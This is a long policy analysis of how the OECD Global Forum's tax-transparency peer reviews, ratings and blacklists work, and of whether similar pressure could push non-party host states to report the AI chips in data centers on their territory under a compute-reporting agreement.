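# Global Forum Peer Reviews and Tax Blacklists as a Model for Pressing Data-Center Host States to Report Compute

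## Tax secrecy, computing power and the states that stay outside the rules

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes is a body of over 170 jurisdictions that checks whether tax authorities can get information from one another. A jurisdiction is a state or territory with its own tax laws, such as Panama or Guam. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts the Global Forum. Experts from other jurisdictions review each member's laws and practice, and the members then approve a rating. Since 2017 the European Union has kept a list of jurisdictions it considers non-cooperative in tax matters, and it asks its member states to penalise dealings with them. Neither body can order a foreign government to change its laws, so both try to make refusal expensive or embarrassing.

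Proposals for a treaty on AI computing power face a similar problem, because a government that has not signed can still host data centers full of AI chips.

### What secrecy costs, and whom it pays

Many states tax their residents on foreign as well as domestic income, but often only a foreign bank has a record of the foreign income. Suppose a dentist in state A keeps $1 million in a bank in state B at 5% interest. She earns $50,000 a year in interest, and if A taxes it at 40%, she owes A $20,000. If B's law forbids the bank to share information with A's tax office, she can leave the account off her tax return at little risk. State A then loses $20,000 a year, which its other residents make up through higher taxes or reduced public services. The bank might charge her 0.5%, or $5,000, and B's government takes part of that in tax.

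In this invented example, B earns far less from the arrangement than A loses, which makes outside pressure plausible. A and its allies could in principle impose a penalty larger than B's gain and still be better off.

When some havens agree to share information, the rest gain more from staying secret. Suppose ten jurisdictions offer secret accounts and nine of them agree to share information. Depositors who want secrecy now have one place to go, and its banks gain customers and can charge more. Bank deposits moved between havens in roughly this way after 2009. A haven that has given up secrecy therefore has its own reason to want the holdout brought in, since it is losing clients to it. Global Forum members call their aim a "level playing field". The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025) describes this as a world where taxpayers choose a jurisdiction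 for legitimate commercial reasons and not for its lack of transparency.

### How tax authorities share information

The older method is exchange on request, in which one tax authority answers another's question about a particular taxpayer or group. For example, French officials who suspect that a restaurant owner in Lyon has an account in Panama can ask Panama's tax authority for the statements. The information has to be "foreseeably relevant" to the asking state's taxes, which rules out speculative searches of a foreign country's bank records. The request succeeds only if somebody in Panama has kept the records, the tax authority has the legal power to obtain them, and it then sends them. Global Forum reviewers assess a jurisdiction on these three points in the same order. The method's weakness is that the French officials must already suspect something.

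Automatic exchange deals with that. It is the regular bulk sending of data on foreigners' financial accounts, mostly under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard of 2014. Each year, for example, a Singapore bank reports a Dutch resident's balance and interest to Singapore's tax authority, which forwards them to the Netherlands. Members have told the Global Forum in its annual surveys that they have made more requests for information since automatic exchange began, because the bulk data expose suspicious accounts and requests then supply the evidence for a case.

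Both methods fail if the name on the account belongs to a shell company. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, trust or account. If a businessman in Milan controls a British Virgin Islands company that owns a Cypriot company with a bank account, he is the beneficial owner. The Global Forum did not require jurisdictions to have beneficial ownership information available until its second round of reviews, which began in 2016. Before that, a jurisdiction could satisfy the reviewers with the names of legal owners, which in this example are companies.

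Under country-by-country reporting, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million report their revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets for each jurisdiction where they operate, and tax authorities exchange these reports. A German carmaker's report might show that an Irish subsidiary with twelve employees books a fifth of the group's profit. This reporting is outside the Global Forum's remit, which the OECD describes as exchange on request plus automatic exchange of data on financial accounts and crypto-assets. It matters here mainly as a precedent for requiring a company to break down its activities by state on a common form.

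### The lists of 2000, 2009 and 2017

In June 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens. They had no or nominal taxes, and they also lacked transparency, refused to exchange information or attracted companies that did no real business there. Those that would not promise reform risked joint penalties and a place on a list of "uncooperative" havens. The campaign lost its most powerful backer in 2001, when the new American administration objected to anything that looked like an attack on low tax rates, and the OECD narrowed its demands to transparency and information exchange. By April 2002 only seven jurisdictions remained on the uncooperative list: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, Monaco, the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Vanuatu. The others had avoided it by promising reform, but most signed few information-exchange agreements in the years that followed.

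The financial crisis revived the effort. At their London summit on 2 April 2009, the G20 leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over. The same day, the OECD sorted jurisdictions by whether they had committed to its standard and had signed at least twelve agreements to exchange information. Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay had made no commitment, but all four did so within a week. Signed agreements were a better test than promises alone, though a haven could reach twelve partly by signing with other havens.

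Partly because of that defect, and following the G20's call, the members restructured the Global Forum in 2009 and gave it a mandate to monitor how jurisdictions applied the standards and to carry out peer reviews. The reviews began in 2010 and looked at practice as well as law.

The EU's finance ministers adopted their own list on 5 December 2017. It named 17 jurisdictions, including Panama, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Another 47 that had promised reforms went onto a monitoring list, which the press called the grey list.

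### Counting chips

In AI policy, "compute" means the computing power of specialised AI chips. A compute agreement would be a treaty under which states report, and perhaps limit, the AI compute they control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. They argue for starting with hardware because AI chips are expensive, frontier developers need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them.

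The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Each party would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and describe how they are connected. Parties would file it within 120 days after the agreement enters into force and update it at least every 90 days.

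The size of the clusters matters because the draft also bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach that limit. A cluster ten times as large would need about ten weeks. A register of clusters therefore also shows roughly where someone could break the rule.

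A host state is the state where a data center is located, whoever owns or uses it. If a host state stays outside the agreement, a company from a party state could keep 50,000 chips there and train models on them remotely, and a register that parties compile for their own territory would not show them. Worse, as other states accept reporting and limits, the outsider becomes more attractive to the customers the agreement is meant to restrain, much as the last bank to offer secrecy becomes more attractive to tax evaders.

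The size of this gap is debatable. Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would likely hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose a presumption against selling chips to states outside the agreement. Because AI chips last only a few years, this embargo would slowly close the gap without the host state's cooperation if every major chip producer joined and smuggling did not undermine it, though chips already in the host state would keep running in the meantime.

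Outsiders can see little of this hardware on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Epoch searched only for large facilities and used public sources, so an intelligence service would do better. Even so, satellites reliably find data centers above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Between that size and the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, the host state probably knows more than anyone else because it has the building permits, grid connections and customs records, much like the state that supervises the dentist's bank.

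Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues discusses restricting outsiders' access to chips through cloud services. The comparison does not cover law or sovereignty.

A compute-reporting system would need two kinds of rule. A reporting rule would set who must declare which chips, to whom and how often. An attribution rule would determine whether a chip counts toward the state where it is located, its owner's state or its user's state. The choice of attribution rule makes no difference for a chip that an American company owns and uses in Texas, but a chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Japanese firm rents could count toward Malaysia, the United States or Japan, depending on the rule.

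Existing law does not settle the matter either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes overlapping claims by the state where a data center stands, the state where its operator is headquartered and the state whose residents store data there. Tax authorities met the same problem and solved it by agreement. Under automatic exchange, the bank's state collects the data, but the account is attributed to the state where its holder lives. A compute agreement could likewise ask host states to report chips that are attributed to other states.

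### Where the talks stand

No compute agreement is in force, and as of late November 2026 no government had announced negotiations on one. The closest equivalent is a conversation between the United States and China.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow the development of its most advanced models. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

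Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise agree closely. Under both, the sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

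The agenda has stayed narrow since. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has mentioned counting or limiting chips. Private talks may go further, but there is no sign of it. The two presidents were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

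The US and Chinese governments disagree over the chips themselves. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The details come second-hand from UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Exporters would need a licence to send chips to a data center in any country if companies from China or other restricted states could use its computing power, above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s. This is one state's export control, not an agreement, but it contains an attribution rule of sorts, since it depends on the nationality of the possible user rather than the location of the chip.

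NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* reported that the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, a separate American initiative, in November. The signatories promise stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, but they have not promised to declare their own chips to one another.

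### The question

If a compute agreement came into force but some host states stayed out, could a system of reviews, ratings, lists and penalties like the one in tax bring them to report the chips on their soil and accept common rules for deciding whose account those chips count toward? That depends on whether the tax pressure worked, meaning that it led jurisdictions to change their laws and practice and so made hiding money harder. It depends just as much on whether the causes of any success in tax are also present for compute. A small financial center that needs access to European banks may give in to pressure that a host state with cheap electricity and its own supply of chips could ignore.

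## How the Global Forum reviews and rates a jurisdiction

A Global Forum review ends with a published overall rating of Compliant, Largely Compliant, Partially Compliant or Non-Compliant. The EU considers this rating when deciding which jurisdictions to put on its tax blacklist, so the rating can matter a great deal to a small financial center.

The first round of reviews ran from 2010 to 2016 and covered 125 jurisdictions. Of these, 119 received a final rating, and the other six did not reach the review of their practice. The second round began in 2016 under a stricter standard and continues because new members keep joining. According to the OECD's handbook, the Global Forum plans no third round for now. Since 2025 it has used a lighter process to follow up on finished reviews.

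### From questionnaire to publication

Under the OECD's *Methodology for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021), the review team usually consists of two expert assessors and a coordinator from the secretariat, the Global Forum's permanent staff. The assessors are public officials from other jurisdictions who have handled exchange of information, and they serve in a personal capacity. At least one should know the type of legal system under review, and another should bring a different perspective.

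Suppose the team is reviewing an island with a large company register, and Spain's tax authority sends it the most requests for information. Before the review starts, the secretariat sends every Global Forum member a questionnaire. Spain has three weeks to report which records it requested (bank, ownership or accounting), how long the answers took and what was missing. It can also report what went well. The team then turns any complaints into questions for the island.

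Spain can ask for changes to the draft report so that neither the public nor the committee that approves it can identify Spain, but the island sees Spain's answers and will know who complained. A large partner has little to fear from this, but a small state that will need the island's help with its next case might prefer not to complain.

The island gets a questionnaire and has six weeks to fill it in. It must supply its laws in English or French, along with statistics on how quickly it answered requests. To assess practice, the team normally looks at a three-year period that ends shortly before the launch, so a review that starts in April covers the three years to the previous 31 December. Any statute counts if it is in force on the day the draft first goes to the approving committee, so a government can fix its laws in the middle of its own review and get credit for it.

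The team then makes an on-site visit of about two to four days. It meets the officials who handle foreign requests and, where relevant, bank supervisors and other regulators. It may also meet people outside government whose role affects the information, such as company service providers or the bar association. If the team cannot meet a relevant body, it may be unable to conclude that the island meets the standard.

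The assessors do not normally read the requests, because these contain confidential information about taxpayers. So if Spain complains that half its requests went unanswered and the island says it answered them all, the team has to get the two to agree on the facts. The team may ask for a copy with the confidential parts blacked out, but the laws of either side may prevent that, and a refusal does not count against the island. This limits what a review can establish, but it also shows that governments will accept outside assessment of a system whose individual files stay confidential.

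After the visit, the secretariat writes a draft in four to six weeks. The assessors have two weeks to comment, the secretariat takes up to a week to revise, the island has six weeks to respond, and the team spends up to two more weeks deciding what to change. The draft must then reach the committee at least seven weeks before its meeting. If everyone keeps to the timetable, about five to six months pass between the visit and the meeting.

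That committee is the Peer Review and Monitoring Group, which has 30 members and was called the Peer Review Group until the end of 2024. If the team and the island agree on the draft and no member of the group raises a substantial objection within four weeks, the group approves the report in writing. Otherwise the group discusses the report element by element. The team explains each rating, the island replies, and members ask questions. The group can consider a revised version at the same meeting.

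### Why one government cannot stop a report

The group decides by consensus, which the Global Forum defines to mean that no one jurisdiction can block approval. This prevents a government from blocking a critical report on itself, as it could in the many international bodies where consensus gives every member a veto. If the island belongs to the group, it joins the discussion as the jurisdiction under review but does not take part in the decision.

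After the group approves the report, all members of the Global Forum have three weeks to object. If none objects, the report is adopted. The island may object at this stage, even if it took no part in the earlier decision, but again it cannot stop the report alone.

The rule does not specify how many objections would stop a report, so several allied governments could in principle hold one up. If the group fails twice to agree, the Steering Group, whose 20 members guide the Global Forum's work, puts the report on the agenda of the next full meeting. If that meeting also fails to adopt it, the Global Forum publishes an explanation that identifies the disputed issue and the objecting jurisdictions.

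Once the members have adopted a report, the secretariat publishes it on the Global Forum's website, with an annex where the jurisdiction can reply and describe its plans. Companies and campaign groups can send in information beforehand, but they take no part in the evaluation.

### The ten elements

Reviewers break the standard into ten "essential elements" under three heads. The wording here condenses the terms of reference in the OECD's handbook.

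| Head | Element | What a jurisdiction has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| A. The information is available | A.1 | Records identify the legal and beneficial owners of companies, partnerships, trusts and similar bodies |
| | A.2 | These bodies keep reliable accounts |
| | A.3 | Banks keep records for all account holders |
| B. The authority can get it | B.1 | The tax authority can obtain the information from whoever holds it, despite secrecy laws |
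| | B.2 | People's rights to notice and appeal do not unduly block or delay exchange |
| C. The authority exchanges it | C.1 | Treaties or other agreements allow effective exchange |
| | C.2 | These agreements cover every relevant partner |
| | C.3 | The information stays confidential |
| | C.4 | Exchange respects the rights of taxpayers and third parties |
| | C.5 | The authority makes and answers requests effectively |

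Some of these requirements are stricter than they look. Under head A, people have to keep the records for at least five years, even if the company has since dissolved, and the government has to check that they do. Under C.2, a relevant partner is any jurisdiction that wants an agreement, so a haven cannot choose its partners for convenience. Joining the multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters meets this requirement for all the other parties at once. Under C.5, a tax authority should either answer a request within 90 days or tell its partner by then how far it has got.

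### Two scales, one for law and one for practice

Reviewers judge the law and its results separately. The OECD's *Note on assessment criteria for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021) gives three possible determinations for the legal framework under each element except C.5, which concerns only what officials do. "In Place" means the framework has no material deficiency. "Needs Improvement" means the element is in place but a material aspect of the law falls short. "Not in Place" means the gap is fundamental and may widely prevent exchange of information, for example because the tax authority cannot get bank records at all.

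Each element then gets a rating, which takes account of both law and practice. The scale has the same four grades as the overall rating, and they differ in how much harm the deficiency does:

- Compliant: there is no material deficiency, and exchange works in practice.
- Largely Compliant: at least one material deficiency has, or probably will have, a limited effect on exchange. Reviewers also give this rating when there is too little experience to judge.
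- Partially Compliant: the effect is significant.
- Non-Compliant: the effect is fundamental.

A deficiency is material if it directly concerns a key aspect of the element. For example, a failure to require ownership records for one type of company is material. An effect is significant if it extends to a large number of cases or a key aspect of the element, and fundamental if it extends to most or all of the key aspects.

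These words leave plenty of room for argument. Suppose, for example, that the island's law does not require limited partnerships to record their owners. If the island has 40 such partnerships alongside 60,000 companies and no other country has ever asked about one, reviewers might still rate A.1 Compliant. If it has 2,000 and Spain has twice failed to get an answer, the effect is probably limited. If a third of the entities on the register are limited partnerships and Spain's requests regularly fail because the owners aren't recorded, the effect is significant. If the law requires no company or partnership to record its owners, the effect is fundamental.

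A rating does not always depend on how many cases a problem has affected. In the first round, some jurisdictions' laws required the tax authority to notify the person under investigation, with no exceptions. Reviewers rated B.2 Partially Compliant even where they found no case in which this had done harm. They reasoned that allowing exceptions is the main point of the element, so a jurisdiction that allows none cannot "largely" comply.

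The legal determination limits the rating. An element that Needs Improvement can be rated Largely Compliant at best, even if nothing has gone wrong in practice. An element that is Not in Place is generally rated Non-Compliant, and reviewers may raise it to Partially Compliant only if they have positive evidence that exchange took place anyway.

A jurisdiction that rarely receives requests is harder to judge, because its laws may never have been tested. In the first round, such cases generally led to a Largely Compliant rating and a recommendation to monitor the matter. Reviewers now have more freedom, and if requests still do not arrive, they may treat this as a sign of low demand and rate the element Compliant.

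### From ten ratings to one

The guidance for the overall rating consists of four rules of thumb:

- If all ten elements are Compliant, the overall rating should be Compliant.
- If one or more are Non-Compliant, the overall rating should not be Compliant.
- If two or more are Largely Compliant, the overall rating should generally be no higher than Largely Compliant.
- If three or more are Partially Compliant, the overall rating should generally be no higher than Partially Compliant.

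Here is how the invented island might fare:

| Element | Finding | Law | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | A third of the register consists of partnerships that need not record their owners | Needs Improvement | Partially Compliant |
| A.2 | The law requires accounts, but many foreign-owned companies could not produce any | In Place | Partially Compliant |
| A.3 | Banks hold complete records | In Place | Compliant |
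| B.1 | The tax authority can demand records but rarely fines those who refuse | In Place | Largely Compliant |
| B.2 | Appeals have not held up any exchange | In Place | Compliant |
| C.1 | The treaties allow exchange of everything the standard covers | In Place | Compliant |
| C.2 | Every state that asked for an agreement has one | In Place | Compliant |
| C.3 | Officials keep foreign requests confidential | In Place | Compliant |
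| C.4 | The treaties protect trade secrets and lawyers' advice | In Place | Compliant |
| C.5 | A fifth of the answers to Spain came late | (none) | Largely Compliant |

The island has six Compliant elements, two Largely Compliant and two Partially Compliant. The two Largely Compliant ratings mean it should get no more than Largely Compliant overall. The cap for Partially Compliant elements does not apply because the island has only two of them, so Largely Compliant is the natural result.

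If reviewers decide that the late answers had a significant effect and lower C.5 to Partially Compliant, the island will have three elements with that rating, and its overall rating should also drop to Partially Compliant.

The dispute may depend on who caused the delay. Under the OECD's guidance, reviewers should not lower a jurisdiction's rating under C.5 if its answers were late solely because it had trouble getting the information from the people who held it. They should assess that problem under B.1. So the island should keep its Largely Compliant rating if the companies were slow to hand over their records, but it may lose that rating if the tax office left the requests unread.

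The OECD describes the rules as guidance that was never meant to be inflexible, and it asks reviewers to weigh the relative importance of the elements, the precedents and the circumstances of the case. The group could rate the island Partially Compliant even with only two elements at that level, reasoning that both concern whether the information exists at all. It could also leave the island at Largely Compliant with three, though it would have to explain why it had treated similar jurisdictions more strictly.

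### How Gabon came to be Non-Compliant

Gabon's second review is an example of this judgement. In the report, published on 29 April 2026, the Global Forum rated Gabon Non-Compliant overall, mainly because of its limited network of exchange partners (OECD, 2026). Gabon signed the multilateral convention in 2014, but twelve years later the convention had still not entered into force there, so 140 potential partners could not send Gabon requests. Reviewers had rated this aspect Compliant in 2016 and now rated it Non-Compliant, although Gabon had not withdrawn from any agreement.

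The ratings for accounting and banking records also fell, from Compliant in 2016 to Partially Compliant. Reviewers had no detailed information on how Gabon supervised and enforced its record-keeping rules, so they could not confirm that the records were available in practice. The rating for legal and beneficial ownership stayed at Partially Compliant.

Those four ratings would have capped Gabon's overall rating at Partially Compliant under the rules of thumb. It was rated one grade lower, presumably because the reviews are meant to ensure that jurisdictions exchange tax information, and most partners cannot write to Gabon to request it.

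The treatment of missing evidence is probably the more useful lesson for anyone thinking of copying the system. A government under review holds most of the relevant records and could try to get better ratings by supplying few of them. That would not have worked for Gabon, because gaps in the evidence lowered its ratings.

The Global Forum reviewed Gabon in two phases, reporting on its laws in 2022 and on its practice in 2026. It allows this for members that handle few requests or none. Guinea, Montserrat and Niue have also had their laws reviewed and are waiting for the second phase, due to start in 2028 or 2029. But if a jurisdiction's laws lack something crucial and it makes no substantial progress within two years, it should get an overall rating of Non-Compliant without any review of its practice.

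### What happens after the rating

A report usually contains recommendations. The Global Forum calls the important ones "in-box" recommendations because they appear in a box in the report, and each addresses a material deficiency. Minor points go into the text and an annex.

Until 2024, jurisdictions reported each year on what they had done about these recommendations, and those that had improved could ask for a supplementary review. In 2025 the Global Forum replaced this with enhanced monitoring, in-depth reviews and thematic reviews. Jurisdictions enter the new system after completing their second-round review.

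Enhanced monitoring is a desk-based review, normally done every two years. Partners again report their experiences, and the jurisdiction assesses its own progress on each recommendation. The secretariat analyses the answers and drafts a short report, which goes to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group and then to all members. A panel of experts from member jurisdictions advises on difficult cases.

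For the first three years that a recommendation remains open, the group urges the jurisdiction to make progress. After that, it asks for a timetable and yearly updates. If the jurisdiction still has not taken the specific action demanded in a monitoring report, the group can lower its rating or order an in-depth review. It can also order an in-depth review if a jurisdiction reverses its reforms.

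A jurisdiction can improve its rating only through an in-depth review, a full reassessment that normally includes an on-site visit. To request one, it must show that it has done enough to make an upgrade likely, and it must normally wait at least a year after its last report. Belize, rated Partially Compliant in 2023, and Vanuatu, rated Partially Compliant since 2019, both rose to Largely Compliant through in-depth reviews in 2026. A jurisdiction that has only changed its laws can ask for a quicker check, but this can change only the legal determinations, not the ratings.

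Thematic reviews look at one issue, such as a new part of the standard, across many jurisdictions. With them, the Global Forum does not have to start another complete round whenever it adds a requirement. They can end in recommendations for particular jurisdictions and may also lead to new ratings.

The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) gives the first results of monitoring. By June 2026 the Global Forum had finished 39 reports analysing 217 in-box recommendations, 76 on laws and 141 on practice. All 82 jurisdictions required to assess themselves in the first group did so. Russia was excluded from the exercise as an exception.

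The 39 reports also made 23 new recommendations to 14 jurisdictions. Thirteen ask a government to show that a law it recently changed works in practice. Three concern backsliding by Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Four follow from partners' complaints that pointed to a wider problem, and France and Ireland are among the jurisdictions concerned, so EU members receive such recommendations too.

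The group has not yet lowered any rating through monitoring or forced any jurisdiction into an in-depth review. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the rule for a persistent lack of progress requires an earlier monitoring report. The first round runs until 2027, so on the ordinary timetable no jurisdiction could have reached that stage. The first 39 also look like the easier cases. They had between five and six in-box recommendations each, whereas the other 42 jurisdictions in the first group have more than ten each on average. It will become clear only in the second round whether the Global Forum is willing to downgrade members that do nothing.

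### Success or leniency?

The Global Forum fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions between 2016 and 29 July 2026. The OECD (2026) reports that 91% are Compliant or Largely Compliant, 6% are Partially Compliant and 3% are Non-Compliant. About a dozen jurisdictions are therefore rated below Largely Compliant.

A successful system would produce a high pass rate, because jurisdictions know the criteria years in advance, can change their laws during the review, and can be reassessed once they have improved. The criteria also expanded in 2016 to include beneficial ownership. The upgrades for Belize and Vanuatu followed actual changes in law and supervision.

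But there are several reasons to doubt that 91% means what it seems to mean.

A jurisdiction can be rated Largely Compliant despite material deficiencies. Belize now has this rating, although partners still could not get complete accounting information in many cases. Tanzania received it in July 2026 despite gaps in its rules on nominees and its definition of beneficial ownership. It also had little experience with information requests because it has few treaty partners. By the OECD's figures, the 81 jurisdictions in the first monitoring group have 657 in-box recommendations, or about eight each, each marking a material deficiency. Most of these jurisdictions have presumably passed.

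The evidence also depends heavily on partners. A review is strongest where a large tax authority has sent many requests and recorded the replies. A jurisdiction that shelters money from poor countries, whose tax offices may send few requests or none, will face few complaints. Even when a partner complains, the assessors have to consider whether the problem was a one-off, which is a sensible precaution against unfair ratings but also makes it easier to pass.

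Governments may also go easy on one another, since the people who approve a report represent governments that will be reviewed themselves, and campaign groups have no vote. The secretariat's drafting, the use of precedents and the ban on single vetoes reduce this risk but cannot rule it out. It would be hard to tell from the published ratings whether reviewers were lenient or jurisdictions were complying.

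The 91% also leaves out jurisdictions without an overall rating. The monitoring system covers 176 jurisdictions, so around 40 have yet to complete a second-round review. Many of these are new members or handle very few requests, and some will probably do worse than average.

The ratings measure exchange of information on request, which helps only once somebody suspects a taxpayer. Most jurisdictions could therefore pass while a lot of money stays hidden. Finding out how much has come to light requires other data, such as bank deposits.

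The figure seems to reflect real progress, measured against a generous pass mark. Nearly all fully reviewed jurisdictions now have the basic laws and an office that answers requests for information, which many of the old tax havens lacked in 2009. It is less certain how well these laws and offices work, and almost two thirds of the recommendations in the first 39 monitoring reports concern practice.

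The ratings are probably most reliable at the bottom of the scale. To be rated Non-Compliant overall, a jurisdiction has to fail badly on something important, and the assessors, the review group and all the members have to accept the finding, with a chance for the government to reply at each stage. An outsider learns much less from a Largely Compliant rating, which can mean a trivial gap, an untested law or accounts that are often missing. Penalties that apply only to ratings below Largely Compliant will seldom fall on a jurisdiction that does not deserve them, but they will miss many that could do better.

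## How states that have not joined are reviewed

The Global Forum also reviews some non-members. Under the OECD's 2021 methodology, these reviews are meant to prevent jurisdictions from gaining a competitive advantage by rejecting the standard or refusing to take part. Otherwise, a tax haven could try to avoid a bad rating by never joining, then keep its secrecy laws and attract depositors from members that had reformed.

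The Global Forum reviews few non-members. In June 2026 it had 173 members and counted only three non-members as relevant to exchange of information on request, according to the OECD. About twenty of the members are territories such as Jersey and Hong Kong, so by a rough count almost forty states were outside the Forum, and most of them faced no review. That is sensible if, as seems likely, foreigners keep little money in those states.

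### From nomination to report

Any member can suggest a non-member for review, so a haven's competitors can start the process. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group discusses non-members regularly and should invite all members to name candidates. To review one, the group needs approval from the Steering Group and then from the members, who decide in writing.

The methodology sets no threshold for relevance, such as a minimum volume of foreign deposits. Members can therefore respond to a new tax haven as soon as they notice it, but they can also overlook a state with powerful allies.

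Before reviewing a state that has not joined, the Global Forum has to tell its government that it can still do so. To join, the government must commit to the standard, accept a review and pay the membership fee. If it declines, it generally has the same opportunities as a member under review, including the chance to host a visit.

A non-member under review has no part in forming the consensus on its report. This disadvantage is smaller than it may appear, because even a member cannot block its own report by itself. But a member's objection can matter if others share it, whereas a non-member's does not count. A non-member also has no vote on the standard or on its competitors' reports.

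If the government refuses to cooperate, the team writes the report anyway, using "the best available information". The group may also consider "other appropriate action", which the methodology does not define.

### Nicaragua

In 2020, for example, the Global Forum concluded after an in-depth analysis that Nicaragua was relevant to its work, according to the OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2020*. It planned to invite Nicaragua to join and to schedule a review.

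Nicaragua had not joined the Global Forum when it was reviewed, and it did not take part in the review. The report came out on 28 March 2023 (OECD catalogue entry, *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, 2023). The assessors worked mainly from publicly available material, according to the OECD's *Global Forum publishes seven new peer review reports*. The Global Forum rated Nicaragua Non-Compliant. The main problem was that bank secrecy restricted access to banking information.

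By then such laws had become unusual. In 2020 the OECD reported that bank secrecy still hindered access in only two of the 125 jurisdictions the Global Forum had reviewed, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago. Nicaragua was therefore the kind of non-member the rule was meant for, although this does not show how much foreign money it had attracted.

The OECD gives the number of relevant non-members but does not name them. There were already three in 2025, according to the OECD's *About the Global Forum*, and Nicaragua is very probably one of them. If so, it had still not joined three years after the report that rated it Non-Compliant.

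### Judging a government that will not answer

Reviewers could assess Nicaragua without its help because a government can do little to hide defects in its laws and treaties. Laws are normally public, so a lawyer in Paris can read whether a statute forbids banks to give customer records to the tax authority. Treaties are also easy to check because the other party has a copy.

Reviewers usually learn how a jurisdiction exchanges information in practice from a questionnaire they send to other tax authorities. Authorities that have an information-exchange agreement with the jurisdiction have a greater responsibility to reply. If Spain, for example, had sent a non-member 40 requests and received nine answers, it could report the letters and their dates whether or not the non-member cooperated. Tax authorities collect this evidence during their own investigations, but no similar record of unanswered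 requests exists for foreign data centers.

Reviewers can also use the work of other bodies. The OECD's methodology tells them to examine any earlier assessment by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. That assessment's conclusions on beneficial ownership can be persuasive if they are recent and circumstances have not changed much.

Spain cannot know why the other 31 requests went unanswered. The records may not exist, the tax authority may have no power to demand them, or nobody may have opened the letters. If the government refuses to talk, the assessors have only Spain's account. That gives an innocent government a reason to take part, but it also makes reports on absent governments less reliable.

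The method works much less well when partners have sent few requests. Global Forum members made more than 28,970 requests in 2023, according to the OECD's *2024 Global Forum Annual Report* (2024), but they are spread very unevenly. Luxembourg alone received 1,114 in 2019. Under the methodology, around ten requests in three years indicates that a jurisdiction has little experience, although reviewers also consider the sums involved and the complexity of the cases.

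Developing countries made only about 11% of the requests for tax information in 2023, so few tax authorities can give evidence about a haven that mainly serves residents of those countries. A haven's bad reputation can also reduce the evidence, because officials who expect a refusal may not bother to send a request. Spain usually has no legal basis for requesting information from a jurisdiction with which it has no agreement.

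A completely closed jurisdiction is still easy to identify because it visibly lacks agreements. A state with reasonable laws and a dozen treaties is harder to assess if nobody has tested them.

The Global Forum can review a member that has received few requests in two phases, as it did with Gabon. The second phase starts once requests have picked up or, at the latest, four years after the first phase began. A single member can insist on an immediate full review if it maintains its objection to the split.

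The procedure is written for members, but reviews of non-members should follow it as far as possible, so the Global Forum could presumably split those reviews too. Waiting makes more sense with a member, which has promised to meet the standard and reports on its progress, than with a non-member, which has made no such promise and may be no easier to assess four years later.

Reviewers could instead count missing evidence against a non-member, as they did with Gabon. But the rating would then partly measure refusal to cooperate, so a Non-Compliant rating would be weaker evidence of actual secrecy for a non-member than for a member that had answered every question.

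### Joining instead

Governments that join are still reviewed, but joining can change how the review goes. Jordan joined in 2019, and RegFollower, a tax news service, reported that Jordan's first review found much the same defect as Nicaragua's, because Jordanian law did not provide access to banking information in most cases. The Global Forum had split the review, so Jordan did not immediately get an overall rating and had two years to improve its laws before it would be rated Non-Compliant.

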